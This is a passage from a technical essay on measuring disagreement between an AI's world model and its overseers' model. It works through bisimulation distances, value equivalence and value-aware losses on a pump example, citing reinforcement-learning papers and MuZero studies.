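where V* is the value under an optimal policy. The proof goes round by round. If the values calculated so far never differ between two states by more than the distance between them, then moving probability around can't change the average value by more than the cost of the move. Adding the difference in reward gives the same guarantee for the next round.

These distances are slow to calculate, because every round requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. Ferns, Castro and colleagues timed the calculation on small problems in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). With a discount of 0.9, the exact distances took 41 seconds on a grid with 36 states and 17 minutes on a coffee-fetching robot problem with 64 states. On a grid with 100 states, the program failed. A version based on total variation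 distance took only 3.4 seconds on the robot problem but was a poor guide to which states could be merged. Drawing ten sample transitions for each state and action used far less memory than the exact method and preserved almost all of its quality.

### A distance between two models

The distance so far compares two states of a single model. For an AI and its overseers, one state has to come from each. Earlier researchers managed this by pooling both models' states into one large model. Nothing in one half of the pooled model ever leads to the other half, so predictions from the two halves never overlap and their total variation distance is always 1, however similar the models are. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, study the direct definition instead. For a state s in model 1 and a state s′ in model 2,

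d₁₂(s, s′) = max over a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁(·| s, a), P₂(·| s′, a); d₁₂) }.

The two models must have the same actions and discount, but they can have different states. As before, the distance limits the difference in optimal values, so |V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| ≤ d₁₂(s, s′).

The pump is small enough to solve by hand. In Case 1 there are three distances to find.

1. Two failed pumps earn nothing for ever, so the distance between them is 0.
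2. A working pump in the AI's model and a failed one in the overseers' model differ by everything the working pump can still earn. That is 9.17, its value when it runs fast.
3. Let x be the distance between the two working pumps. Under "slow" they earn the same and both survive, which adds nothing new. Under "fast" they also earn the same, but the predictions differ. The cheapest rearrangement leaves 95% of the probability on "working" in both models, leaves 1% on "failed" in both, and moves the other 4% from "working" to "failed".

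The distance therefore satisfies

x = 0.9 × (0.95x + 0.04 × 9.17),

which gives x = 2.28. Starting from zero instead, the first rounds give 0, 0.036 and 0.099, and later rounds climb to the same figure.

In Case 2 the AI's working pump is worth more on "slow", so its distance from a failed pump is 9.0. With a failure rate of 20% in the overseers' model, 80% of the probability stays on "working" in both and 15% has to move:

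x = 0.9 × (0.80x + 0.15 × 9.0),

so x = 4.34. For the lamp, the first round gives a difference in reward of zero, and every later round moves probability at no cost. The distance stays at 0.

The same method handles models that divide the world into different states. In the earlier example, the AI distinguishes smooth pumps from vibrating ones, while the overseers call both "working", with an average failure rate of 1.05%. Total variation distance is undefined here because the two models don't list the same states. The bisimulation distance from the overseers' "working" state is 0.43 for a smooth pump and 2.64 for a vibrating one. The larger distance for the vibrating pump is a warning that overseers would miss if they looked only at the average failure rate.

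Tao and colleagues prove that the distance is the same in both directions and that it obeys a triangle inequality across three models:

d₁₂(s, s′) ≤ d₁₃(s, s″) + d₃₂(s″, s′).

Let model 3 be the real world. If the AI's and the overseers' working pumps are 2.28 apart, they can't both be less than 1.14 from the real one. So when the two models disagree, at least one of them is off by at least half the distance between them, but the distance doesn't show which.

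They also prove that, when the models share the same states, the distance between matching states never exceeds a bound based on total variation distance. On the pump, this bound equals the one from the old simulation lemma, 3.6 in Case 1 and 13.5 in Case 2. They use the bound to derive how many sampled transitions are enough to estimate the distance. Their formula requires about 60,000 samples of each action in each state of the pump to come within 1.0 of the true distance with 95% confidence. This is very cautious, since the 10,000 simulated runs described earlier estimate the AI's failure rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, an error that changes the distance by less than 0.1.

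### Carrying a choice from one model to the other

People who compare two models usually want to know what happens if they act on one and the other is right. Tao and colleagues give a bound for this too. Take a policy π from model 1 and use it in model 2, where a map f matches each state of model 2 to the state of model 1 whose action it should copy. The regret in model 2 is then at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest distance between matched states) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (largest regret of π in model 1).

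If π is already optimal in model 1, the second term is zero. In the lamp example, the whole bound is then zero, so either side can adopt the other's optimal policy without any loss in value. If π falls short of optimal in model 1, as an operator's rule that depends on the lamp might, the bound grows by 19 times the shortfall.

The bound is too large to be useful for the real disagreements about failure rates. For the AI's choice, the bound on regret in the overseers' model is 20 × 2.28, or about 46, in Case 1 and about 87 in Case 2. The true regrets are 2.10 and zero. No regret in the overseers' model can exceed 9.0, so the bound adds no information unless the distance is below 0.45.

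Tao and colleagues tested the bound on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, with 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. The bound held in every trial, while an older measure of the distance between models, which had no such proof, was sometimes lower than the actual regret. The trials are good evidence that the theorem is safe to rely on, but they don't make a bound of 46 more useful to the people running the pump.

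### Why the harmless disagreement looks larger

The pump's results so far are easier to judge side by side.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 (lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Simulation lemma, old bound | 3.6 | 13.5 | 90 |
| Simulation lemma, tight bound | 2.65 | 5.74 | 9 |
| Bisimulation distance | 2.28 | 4.34 | 0 |
| Actual gap in the value of "always fast" | 2.28 | 3.33 | 0 |
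| Actual gap in the best achievable value | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret from acting on the AI's model if the overseers are right | 2.10 | 0 | 0 |

Bisimulation distance improves on prediction error by handling the lamp correctly. But it still assigns a larger distance to Case 2, where both models recommend "slow", than to Case 1, where they recommend different speeds.

One way to see why is to imagine two pumps, one obeying each model, with a single operator who always sets them to the same speed. The pumps fail together as often as their two failure rates allow. The operator tries to make their earnings differ as much as possible, and the bisimulation distance is the expected discounted total of those differences. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) cites a general theorem of this kind, which Norm Ferns and Doina Precup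 proved in 2014.

In Case 2 the operator's best plan is to run both pumps fast until the overseers' pump breaks and the AI's doesn't, then run the AI's pump slowly for 9.0. Neither the AI nor its overseers would do this, but the distance is still 4.34 because it has to cover every sequence of actions, including ones that are suboptimal under both models.

An upper bound is informative when it is small. If the distance is 0.01, the best achievable values can't differ by more than 0.01. If it is 4.34, they may differ by anywhere from 0 to 4.34, and in Case 2 they are equal. Ranking disagreements by such a bound therefore ranks them by how much harm remains possible, which may be much more than the harm they cause.

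A further reason, which would remain even if the bound were exact, is that the distance compares a state's value between the two models, while a choice depends on comparing "fast" with "slow" within each model. The value of "fast" drops further in Case 2 than in Case 1, but it falls below the 9.0 that "slow" is worth only in Case 1. A measure of how far a value moves cannot show this unless it also accounts for the alternative.

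### Counting only the actions someone would take

Castro's remedy for the pessimism is to fix a policy and compare states only under the actions that this policy takes. His *on-policy* distance drops the maximum over actions:

d^π(s, s′) = |r^π(s) − r^π(s′)| + γ W(P^π(·| s), P^π(·| s′); d^π),

where r^π and P^π are the average reward and the next-state probabilities under π. It limits the difference in the value of that policy, |V^π(s) − V^π(s′)| ≤ d^π(s, s′). Tao and colleagues show that the definition and the bound carry over to two models.

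In the pump example, the distance for "always fast" is 2.28 in Case 1 and 3.33 in Case 2, which equal the actual gaps in value. The distance for "always slow" is zero in both cases because neither model predicts that a slow pump will fail.

Lobel and Parr show that the regret from following one model's best policy in the other is at most the sum of two errors in value, one for each model's best policy. In Case 1 those policies are "always fast", with an error of 2.28, and "always slow", with an error of 0, so the sum is 2.28, close to the true regret of 2.10. In Case 2 "always slow" is the best policy in both models, and the sum is 0. This bound therefore ranks the two cases correctly. Lobel and Parr then replace each error with the worst case over all policies, which is necessary for a bound that depends only on δ and ε. The result is double the tight simulation bound, 5.3 in Case 1 and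 11.5 in Case 2, so the harmless case again has the larger bound.

So most of the damage comes from policies that nobody would follow. But finding each model's best policy means solving both models, and anyone who has done that can check directly whether the choices match. When a system is too large to solve, people have to settle for a set of policies they think might matter.

On-policy distance also treats the lamp differently. Suppose the operator follows the earlier rule, fast on green and slow on red, and both models put the failure rate at 5%. The pump is then worth 6.90 in the AI's model and 9.0 in the overseers'. The on-policy distance between the two working states is now 3.48 instead of 0. It should be above 0 because the values differ, but 3.48 is well above the actual gap of 2.10. Running fast earns an extra 0.1 per step but can break the pump, so the two effects partly cancel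 in the value. The distance adds them as if both changed the value in the same direction.

Castro also objects that the original metric compares only actions with the same name. In his example, action a earns K per step from one state and action b earns K per step from another. With a discount of 0.9, both states are worth 10K, yet the distance between them is 10K. A "lax" version of bisimulation, which Tao and colleagues extend to two models, pairs each action with its closest counterpart and gives a distance of zero.

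The lax distance may be an improvement for merging states inside one agent, but using it to compare an AI with its overseers would be a serious mistake. Suppose that in the AI's model, turning a valve left keeps the plant running and turning it right stops it, while in the overseers' model the effects are reversed. The lax distance between the two models is zero, yet acting on the wrong one stops the plant. The original metric correctly gives a large distance here. Castro acknowledges that considering the worst case is desirable for some purposes, such as guaranteeing safe behaviour.

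### Learning the distance from data

A robot with a camera has far too many states to list, so later researchers train a neural network to approximate the distance. The network, called an encoder, turns each observation into a short list of numbers, called a code. Training adjusts the codes until the distance between any two matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the codes that come next. If this succeeds, two camera images that differ only in the colour of a lamp get the same code.

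Amy Zhang and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with Deep Bisimulation for Control, an algorithm that learns an on-policy distance and a way of acting at the same time. To avoid solving transport problems, it assumes that predictions of the next code follow a bell curve, for which a related form of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that this change and the use of a learned prediction model together break the conditions under which earlier researchers proved that a unique distance exists. They identify two ways training can go wrong.

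The codes can grow without bound because the target distance depends on predicted codes. If the predictions lie slightly too far apart, the encoder spreads the real codes to match, which pushes the next predictions further apart. But a true bisimulation distance can't exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 for the pump, so Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong use this bound to cap the size of the codes.

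The codes can also collapse to a single point. If every state the agent visits gives the same reward, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the on-policy formula. This would happen at the pump under a policy of always running slowly. Every step gives a reward of 0.9 and no pump fails, so smooth and vibrating pumps get the same code. If the plant later switches to running fast, the encoder will have discarded the vibration, the one feature that predicts a breakdown. To prevent collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add a reward for reaching states that the model predicts badly, and they train the encoder so that the action taken between two consecutive states can be inferred from their codes.

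They tested these remedies on a pole-balancing task in which the agent earned rewards only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. Deep Bisimulation for Control did poorly, although soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that doesn't use bisimulation, solved the task. When they added random numbers to the observations, soft actor-critic failed too, but their own version, with capped codes and the extra reward, still succeeded. They warn that an agent that discards information as irrelevant may make unsafe decisions in situations it hasn't met. The better such an encoder works on its current task, the less information it keeps for other tasks, such as one in which the lamp is a warning light.

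Another learned distance, MICo, which Castro and colleagues published in 2021, does not use transport. It draws a next state independently from each prediction and averages the distance between the pairs. This takes little compute, but because the draws are independent, a state with an uncertain future has a nonzero distance from itself. The effect is large in the pump example. Under "always fast" with a failure rate of 5%, the overseers' working pump is 3.14 from itself and only 3.05 from the AI's working pump in Case 1. If this distance were used to measure disagreement, the overseers would appear to agree with the AI more than with themselves. SimSR avoids the problem by measuring the angle between codes, which is always zero between a code and itself.

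Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the on-policy distance misses how rewards vary because it compares only their averages. In their example, a policy chooses at random between two actions in each of two states, earning 0 or 1 with equal probability, but one of the actions differs between the states. Both average rewards are ½, and the on-policy distance is zero. They change the reward term to the average absolute difference between rewards, which makes the distance positive. They also let training adjust the relative weight of immediate rewards and later states.

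They added the revision to MICo and SimSR and tested both on nine simulated robot tasks with camera input, attaching each method to an existing agent, DrQ-v2. The original versions did worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine tasks. With the revision, MICo beat plain DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. On the Reacher Hard task, MICo's score rose from 307 to 963. The bisimulation results come from three runs per task, and some varied widely.

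The revised formula improves an agent's scores, but that doesn't make it better for comparing models. In the example, the same calculation gives the first state an average reward difference of ½ from itself, the same as from the second state. Whenever a policy acts at random, the revised formula will give a nonzero distance between two models that agree on everything.

### Do learned distances filter out distractions?

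Most papers on learned distances report only the agent's final score, which does not show whether the distance produced the improvement. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the possible causes. They compared five distance-learning methods, including Deep Bisimulation for Control, its capped version, MICo and SimSR, with two baselines, soft actor-critic and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the next reward and the next code but uses no distance between states. The comparison covered 370 combinations of task and distraction, using 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with camera images.

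They also introduced a direct test of whether an encoder ignores distractions, the *denoising factor*. For the pump, it would work like this. Take a working pump with a green lamp and measure how far its code is from that of the same pump with a red lamp. Then measure how far it is from the codes of other states the agent visits. If S is the average distance to the same state with a different distraction and O is the average distance to other states, the denoising factor is

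(O − S)/(O + S).

A perfect encoder scores 1. A score of 0 means that changing the lamp moves the code as far as changing the state does.

SimSR did best on most of the numerical tasks, and RAP on most of the camera tasks. But the two baselines also performed well, and Deep Bisimulation for Control came last overall. The usual test of these methods, a greyscale video playing behind the robot, was barely harder than a plain background. The hardest camera setting had random noise in every background pixel.

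Further tests suggested that much of the success had other causes. SimSR's performance on noisy numerical tasks depended heavily on the part of its training that predicts the next code, which DeepMDP also does. Normalising the codes (rescaling them to a standard size) helped most of the methods. This change alone raised DeepMDP's score on turning an object with a robot finger from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, above SimSR's 885.

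In the most telling experiment, Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of learning a distance. They let a soft actor-critic agent collect the data and trained a separate encoder on it. Each method therefore learned from the same kind of experience, and only its training signal shaped the encoder's codes. Learning a distance filtered out some of the noise. Learning to predict the next code filtered out more, and adding a distance to that prediction generally brought no further improvement.

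This seems hard to reconcile with the gains that Zhang and colleagues report, but the experiments differ. They used the standard versions of their tasks and a different underlying agent. When they removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered, they didn't try replacing the distance with next-code prediction. Their revised distance may well improve on older distances but not on simpler ways of training an encoder.

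Luo and colleagues also explain why the original bisimulation metric's guarantee doesn't carry over to the learned versions. The original is provably unaffected by any distraction that evolves on its own and has no effect on rewards. But it is hard to approximate, so all five methods start from on-policy distances or MICo instead. An on-policy distance is unaffected by a distraction only if the policy is too, and MICo generally gives no such guarantee when outcomes are random. The training data add another error because they include rewards the agent earned under earlier policies.

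For a pump with a handful of states, overseers can compute the exact bisimulation distance and trust that it ignores the lamp. With a learned distance, they would have to check this by changing only the lamp and seeing whether the encoding changes. They can run that check only for distractions they have thought of and already know are safe to ignore.

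## Value equivalence: stating which policies and values count

Bisimulation distance covers every sequence of actions, so it is larger for the harmless disagreement in Case 2 than for the reversal in Case 1. With value equivalence, people first list the policies and values they care about, then compare the two models only on those.

Grimm and colleagues gave the definition in 2020, using the Bellman operator, or one-step lookahead. Let Π be a set of policies and F a set of functions, each of which gives a number to every state. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to Π and F if

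T₁v = T₂v for every policy in Π and every function v in F,

where T₁ and T₂ are the policy's Bellman operators in the two models. Any planning method that uses only those policies and functions will then produce the same results in both.

In Case 1, where the failure rates are 1% and 5%, both models return 0.9 + 0.9v(working) for a working pump under "slow", whatever v is. They are therefore value equivalent for "always slow" and every possible function. Under "fast" their results differ by

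0.9 × 0.04 × (v(working) − v(failed)),

which is zero only if v gives a working pump and a failed one the same value. If v is 9.0 for a working pump and 0 for a failed one, the lookahead for "fast" gives 9.02 in the AI's model and 8.70 in the overseers'. For "slow" it gives 9.0 in both. So the models agree perfectly about "slow" and still choose differently. Overseers who had tested the AI's model only on the policy in use, running slowly, would have found nothing wrong with it.

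### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Suppose the overseers accept any model that is value equivalent to their own for a given list of policies and functions. Adding to the list can only remove models from the accepted set. Grimm and colleagues prove that once the list holds every policy and every function, at most one model remains, a perfect copy of the original. In their paper the original is the true world, so the result is reassuring for anyone learning a model, because a long enough list will pin down the truth. For people comparing an AI with its overseers, a complete list has a drawback, because it makes every difference count, even the colour of the indicator lamp.

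Adding a function that is a weighted sum of functions already on the list rules out no more models. Likewise, once "always fast" and "always slow" are included, adding any other policy for the pump, even one that mixes the speeds, rules out no more models.

When there are finitely many states, Grimm and colleagues also limit how much freedom remains. Suppose the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities can vary. With |S| states and |A| actions, a model makes |S||A| predictions, each with |S| − 1 free probabilities, because the last one must bring the total to 1. If the list contains m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, the number of free probabilities is at most

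|S|(|S||A| − mk).

Policies and functions multiply here because each policy's lookahead applies to each function.

The pump with a lamp has four states and two actions, so its model starts with 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 free probabilities. With both speeds on the list and one function, the bound is 4 × (8 − 2), which is still 24. Two functions lower it to 16, three to 8 and four to 0. The first function may rule out no models, because it could give every state the same number, and its expected value would then be the same under every model. If the second separates working pumps from failed ones, the 16 probabilities still free all concern the lamp. With only "slow" on the list, the bound never falls below 16, because no function applied to slow steps constrains what happens at full speed.

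Larger problems leave far more probabilities free. A model with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 free probabilities, and matching ten functions under four policies still leaves up to 36,000 of them free.

That freedom helps when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity either to predict the next state as well as possible or to match the true world's lookaheads on a list of functions. They then planned with each model in small simulated tasks, such as moving between four rooms and catching a falling object. The models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

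### Matching only the values of policies

The 2020 definition requires people to choose the functions as well as the policies, and it is rarely obvious which functions a planner will need. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to choose functions. It applies each model's Bellman operator k times instead of once and requires the two models to agree on the result. As k grows, the starting function matters less, and in the limit the result is the value of the policy. Two models are *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in both models from every state.

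This condition is easier to meet. Even when the list includes every policy, many models can satisfy it, because errors in their transitions may cancel out in the values. Grimm and colleagues trained one such model on a grid divided into four rooms, where diagonal moves are impossible. Every policy had the same value in the model as on the real grid, but when they ran the best policy inside the model, the simulated agent made many diagonal moves. The simulated route was therefore a poor forecast of the agent's path on the real grid.

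If a model is proper value equivalent to the world for all deterministic policies (those that never choose at random), then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the world. This holds only when "optimal" means having the highest expected value. A planner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes needs a stronger condition, which is discussed in a later section on rare disasters.

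The guarantee also depends on a complete list of policies. Grimm and colleagues point out that removing one policy can break the guarantee if that policy is the only optimal one. In Case 1, with only "always slow" on the list, the two models are proper value equivalent because "slow" is worth 9.0 in both. The missing policy is optimal if the AI is right about the failure rate, but if the overseers are right, it is a bad policy that the AI's model overvalues. The list therefore needs to include bad policies that a model might overvalue, as well as good ones.

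A good choice doesn't require equal values. In Case 2, "fast" has different values in the two models, so they are not proper value equivalent, although "slow" is the best choice in both. The two models of the lamp also fail the test if the list includes a rule that sets the speed by the lamp's colour. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a difference matters to the choice, although passing it with a complete list does show that the difference is harmless.

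### Allowing for small errors

Two estimated models will almost never agree exactly, so exact value equivalence has the same weakness as exact bisimulation. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allow the results after k lookahead steps to differ by up to a tolerance, ε. Suppose the list holds every policy, and the functions are estimates of those policies' values, each wrong by at most e. The regret from planning with the model and acting in the world is then at most

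2(ε + 2γᵏe)/(1 − γᵏ).

For the pump, we treat the overseers' model as the world and use its exact policy values, so e = 0. In Case 1, the largest one-step difference is 0.9 × 0.04 × 9.0 = 0.324, and the bound is 20 times that, about 6.5. Comparing full policy values gives a bound of twice the largest gap in value, about 4.6. In Case 2, the two bounds are about 24 and 6.7. The actual regret is 2.10 in Case 1 and zero in Case 2, so both bounds, like the earlier ones, are larger for the harmless case.

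The theory previously gave a planning guarantee only for models that exactly matched the value of every deterministic policy. The guarantee now also covers models with small errors, and when the policy values are exact, halving ε halves the possible regret.

### New options can make an old difference matter

The disagreement in Case 2 becomes a reversal when the alternative to "fast" is worth only 5.0, for example if the plant's owner forbids slow running and offers to buy the pump for a payment worth 5.0. Following the AI's model would then lose 1.43 if the overseers are right, and selling the pump would lose 1.90 if the AI is right.

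The two models choose differently if the alternative is worth between 3.57 and 6.90, their values for "fast", and agree on the choice if it is worth more or less than that. The overseers can therefore work out in advance which offers would make the disagreement reverse the choice. In Case 1 the range is narrower, from 6.90 to 9.17, but it includes the value of "slow", 9.0.

A new task, like a new option, can make a difference between two models matter. In the gridworld, for example, a colour marker is irrelevant to one task but identifies the real goal in another. Researchers who find two models equivalent should therefore state which options and tasks the finding covers, and repeat the comparison when these change.

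### Whose values define the set

So far, all the values have come from the AI's reward, which may leave out something the overseers care about. Suppose a failed pump leaks oil into a tray or a river. The reward counts only earnings, and a failed pump earns nothing wherever it leaks. In both models, the failure rate is 1% per fast step. In the AI's model every leak goes into the tray, while in the overseers' model half reach the river.

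Every policy has the same value in both models, so the models are proper value equivalent for all policies. They also meet the stricter 2020 definition for every value function that the reward can produce, since all of those functions give both kinds of failure a value of zero. "Fast" is the best choice in both models, with a value of 9.17.

But the overseers consider a river leak as bad as losing 20 steps of fast running. In their model, each fast step carries an expected harm of 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.1, which cancels the extra income from running fast. After subtracting this harm, "fast" is worth 8.26, while "slow" is still worth 9.0. In the AI's model, "fast" is still worth 9.17 because no oil reaches the river. The difference between the models that looked harmless now reverses the ranking of the two policies, and acting on the AI's model loses 0.74 if the overseers are right.

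The approximate theory shows that agreement on one set of values may guarantee little about another. If two models agree to within ε on the functions tested, their results on a new function can differ by up to ε + 2γᵏβ, where β is the distance from the new function to the nearest tested one, measured at the state where those two functions differ most. The harm function is 0 for the tray and 20 for the river, so a function that treats the two failures alike must differ from it by at least 10. Even with ε = 0, the results after one step can then differ by up to 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18. This is also the largest difference that any two models could have, so agreement on earnings guarantees nothing about the leak.

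Current methods carry the same risk. *VPFlow* (2026) uses a model learned from recorded data to plan how to reach goals, and it treats two predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for the goal. A robot standing in wet paint one metre to the left of its goal may therefore count as the same as a robot standing on dry floor one metre to the right.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any number of states from four upwards, some environments have transitions that cannot be determined from a single reward, even if we know the values of every policy at every discount. Adding different reward functions helps. With at least as many reward functions as states, almost any choice of them determines all the transition probabilities.

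To account for the leak, we therefore add the overseers' cost functions to the list. Two models then count as equivalent only if every policy has the same expected earnings and the same expected harm in both. The pump models fail this test, because "always fast" has an expected discounted harm of 0.92 in the overseers' model and zero in the AI's.

Requiring a model to match the harm as well as the earnings leaves fewer acceptable models. The pump with two kinds of failure has three states and 12 free probabilities. Matching the earnings leaves up to 6 of them free, all concerning where the oil goes, and matching the harm as well leaves none. Overseers comparing two finished models only have to do some extra calculation and perhaps review a longer list of disagreements. An AI that has to learn such a model needs more capacity, as well as data on leaks, which are rare.

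Grimm and colleagues (2022) showed the capacity problem on the four-room grid. They limited how complex the learned transition tables could be and trained the tables to match between 1 and 19 random functions. Some of the simplest models planned better when they had fewer functions to match, probably because they could match those few more accurately. A long list of harms could therefore make a small model worse at planning overall. Overseers whose models have limited capacity would do better to start with the harms serious enough to change a decision.

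A model may also learn more than its rewards require. Letcher and colleagues trained agents that estimate the values of actions without using an explicit model, then searched for the transitions that would make those estimates consistent with one another. One agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and earned rewards only for bringing its fingertip to one of four positions. The recovered model also predicted the arm's velocity accurately, and policies planned inside it were nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, a task the training had never rewarded.

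This is encouraging, but it probably doesn't extend to the leak. An arm's velocity determines where its fingertip goes next, so an agent has to account for velocity to estimate rewards based on position. Where the oil goes has no effect on the pump's earnings, so predicting earnings doesn't require a model to learn it.

In a second task, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents to drive a car up a hill, one with position goals and the other with velocity goals. By squared error, the two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They evidently had much the same errors, so agreement between separately trained agents is weak evidence that either is right.

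### MuZero and the policies it has not tried

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known practical case. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three neural networks. The first turns an observation, such as an image of the board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy, which is the probability of choosing each action. To pick a move, MuZero uses these networks to search a tree of possible futures, concentrating on actions with high probability under the predicted policy.

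Training works on recorded play. From some point in a game, the model predicts five steps ahead, given the actions that MuZero actually took. At each step, training compares

- the predicted reward with the observed reward;
- the predicted value with the final result, or in Atari with the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest;
- the predicted policy with the actions the search favoured.

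It then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the errors. A hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or hold enough information to redraw the board.

This was enough for MuZero to match its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. MuZero also beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that a simplified version of MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. But it does this only for the policy MuZero is currently following, whereas the planning guarantee requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. When they added a store of past policies to the training, performance on the Atari games improved slightly.

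He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate MuZero's learned model is for other policies. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a series of actions with the total the real environment gave.

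For the policy that produced the training data, predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with every further step, even within the five or ten steps covered in training. He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. On the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the policies the same agents adopted later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different scores.

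These errors limit what the agent can discover by planning. He and colleagues removed the predicted policy from the search, so that it explored all actions equally. On the pole task, this search did much worse with the learned model than with the true one, and on the other two tasks it failed completely. Restoring the predicted policy helped, partly because it kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

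Schrittwieser and colleagues had reported that in Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect simulator, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. This is compatible with He and colleagues' result because the predicted policy still guided the search. He and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to later versions of MuZero with added training objectives, such as making predicted hidden states match the ones that follow.

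The overseers most need accurate predictions about actions the AI doesn't usually take, such as a safer alternative or a shortcut it might adopt later. MuZero's model is least accurate for those actions. If a pump controller were trained the same way, almost entirely on slow running, its predictions could match its overseers' for "slow" but be badly wrong for "fast", as may have happened in Case 1.

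Inspecting the hidden states doesn't solve the problem. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into images. For the board games Go and Gomoku, the images stayed close to the real board for several predicted steps and became blurry by the twentieth. For three Atari games they deteriorated sooner, and in Breakout the ball was missing before the model had predicted any steps. The agent still scored 359 on average, compared with 383 for one trained without the extra network. Playing Breakout well requires tracking the ball, so the model probably did represent the ball and the extra network failed to draw it.

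*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes that representations built for forecasting and those built for deciding need different tests. For a model like MuZero's, the relevant test compares its predicted values with real outcomes, using the policies and costs the overseers have listed.

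## Weighting prediction errors by their effect on value

Value equivalence is a pass-or-fail test, and two estimated models nearly always fail it, so the overseers want to know how serious the failure is. Engineers also need a numerical measure, because they train a model by adjusting it to reduce some measure of its error, called the *loss*. The usual losses depend only on probabilities, so a mistake about the indicator lamp can add as much to the loss as a mistake about a breakdown. Methods for *decision-aware model learning* weight each error by its effect on values or choices. Researchers designed them for training, but most of the formulas can also score the difference between two finished models.

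### From the Bellman update to a loss

Most world models learn by *maximum likelihood*, which selects the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) call this "an overkill" because it ignores how the planner will use the model. A planner built on Bellman updates needs the transition probabilities only to compute the expected value of the next state.

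Their loss follows directly from that. Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ the learned model's. If the rewards are the same, the two Bellman updates of a value function V differ by

γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′).

Without the constant γ, this is the *value-weighted error*. Value-aware model learning squares it and averages the result over the states and actions in the data:

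loss = average of ( Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) )².

For the pump, let P be the overseers' model, and let V be 9 for a running pump and 0 for a failed one. In Case 1, the two models' probabilities that the pump keeps running on "fast" differ by 0.04, so the value-weighted error for "fast" is 0.04 × 9 = 0.36. In Case 2, the error is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. The value-weighted error for the lamp is zero because its colour doesn't affect V. Maximum likelihood would give the lamp error an infinite penalty, because the AI's model gives probability 0 to the colour that the overseers' model gives probability 1.

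So the lamp no longer affects the score, but Case 2 still scores almost four times as high as Case 1, and 14 times as high once the errors are squared. The loss measures how far the estimate for "fast" moves without comparing it with "slow", which is worth 9.0. In Case 1, the two models' one-step lookaheads for "fast" fall on either side of 9.0. In Case 2 they are 8.70 and 7.48, which are further apart but both below 9.0.

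The average error also depends on how often each kind of step occurs in the data. If only one logged step in a hundred was fast, the average squared error in Case 1 falls from 0.13 to 0.0013, although the disagreement is the same and still reverses the choice. An auditor who weights errors by how often each step appears in the operating logs would see almost no error. She should also weight them by how often the AI would take each step under the policy it proposes.

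### Which value function to use

The loss needs V, which the planner can't compute until it has a model. Farahmand and colleagues' solution is to choose a set F of value functions that the planner might use and take the worst case:

loss = average of the largest ( Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) )² for any V in F.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that this loss gave more accurate values and higher rewards than maximum likelihood in a small test problem where the model could represent the dynamics only coarsely.

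The worst-case error depends on the choice of F. If F contains every function between 0 and 10, the error is ten times the total variation distance, which is 0.4 in Case 1, 1.5 in Case 2 and 10 for the lamp. The lamp again has the largest error because F includes functions that depend on its colour. At the other extreme, Farahmand (2018) points out in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* that if F contains only constant functions, every model scores zero, however wrong it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that a feature has no effect on the loss only if it is irrelevant to every value function in the set. As with value equivalence, choosing F requires deciding in advance what may matter.

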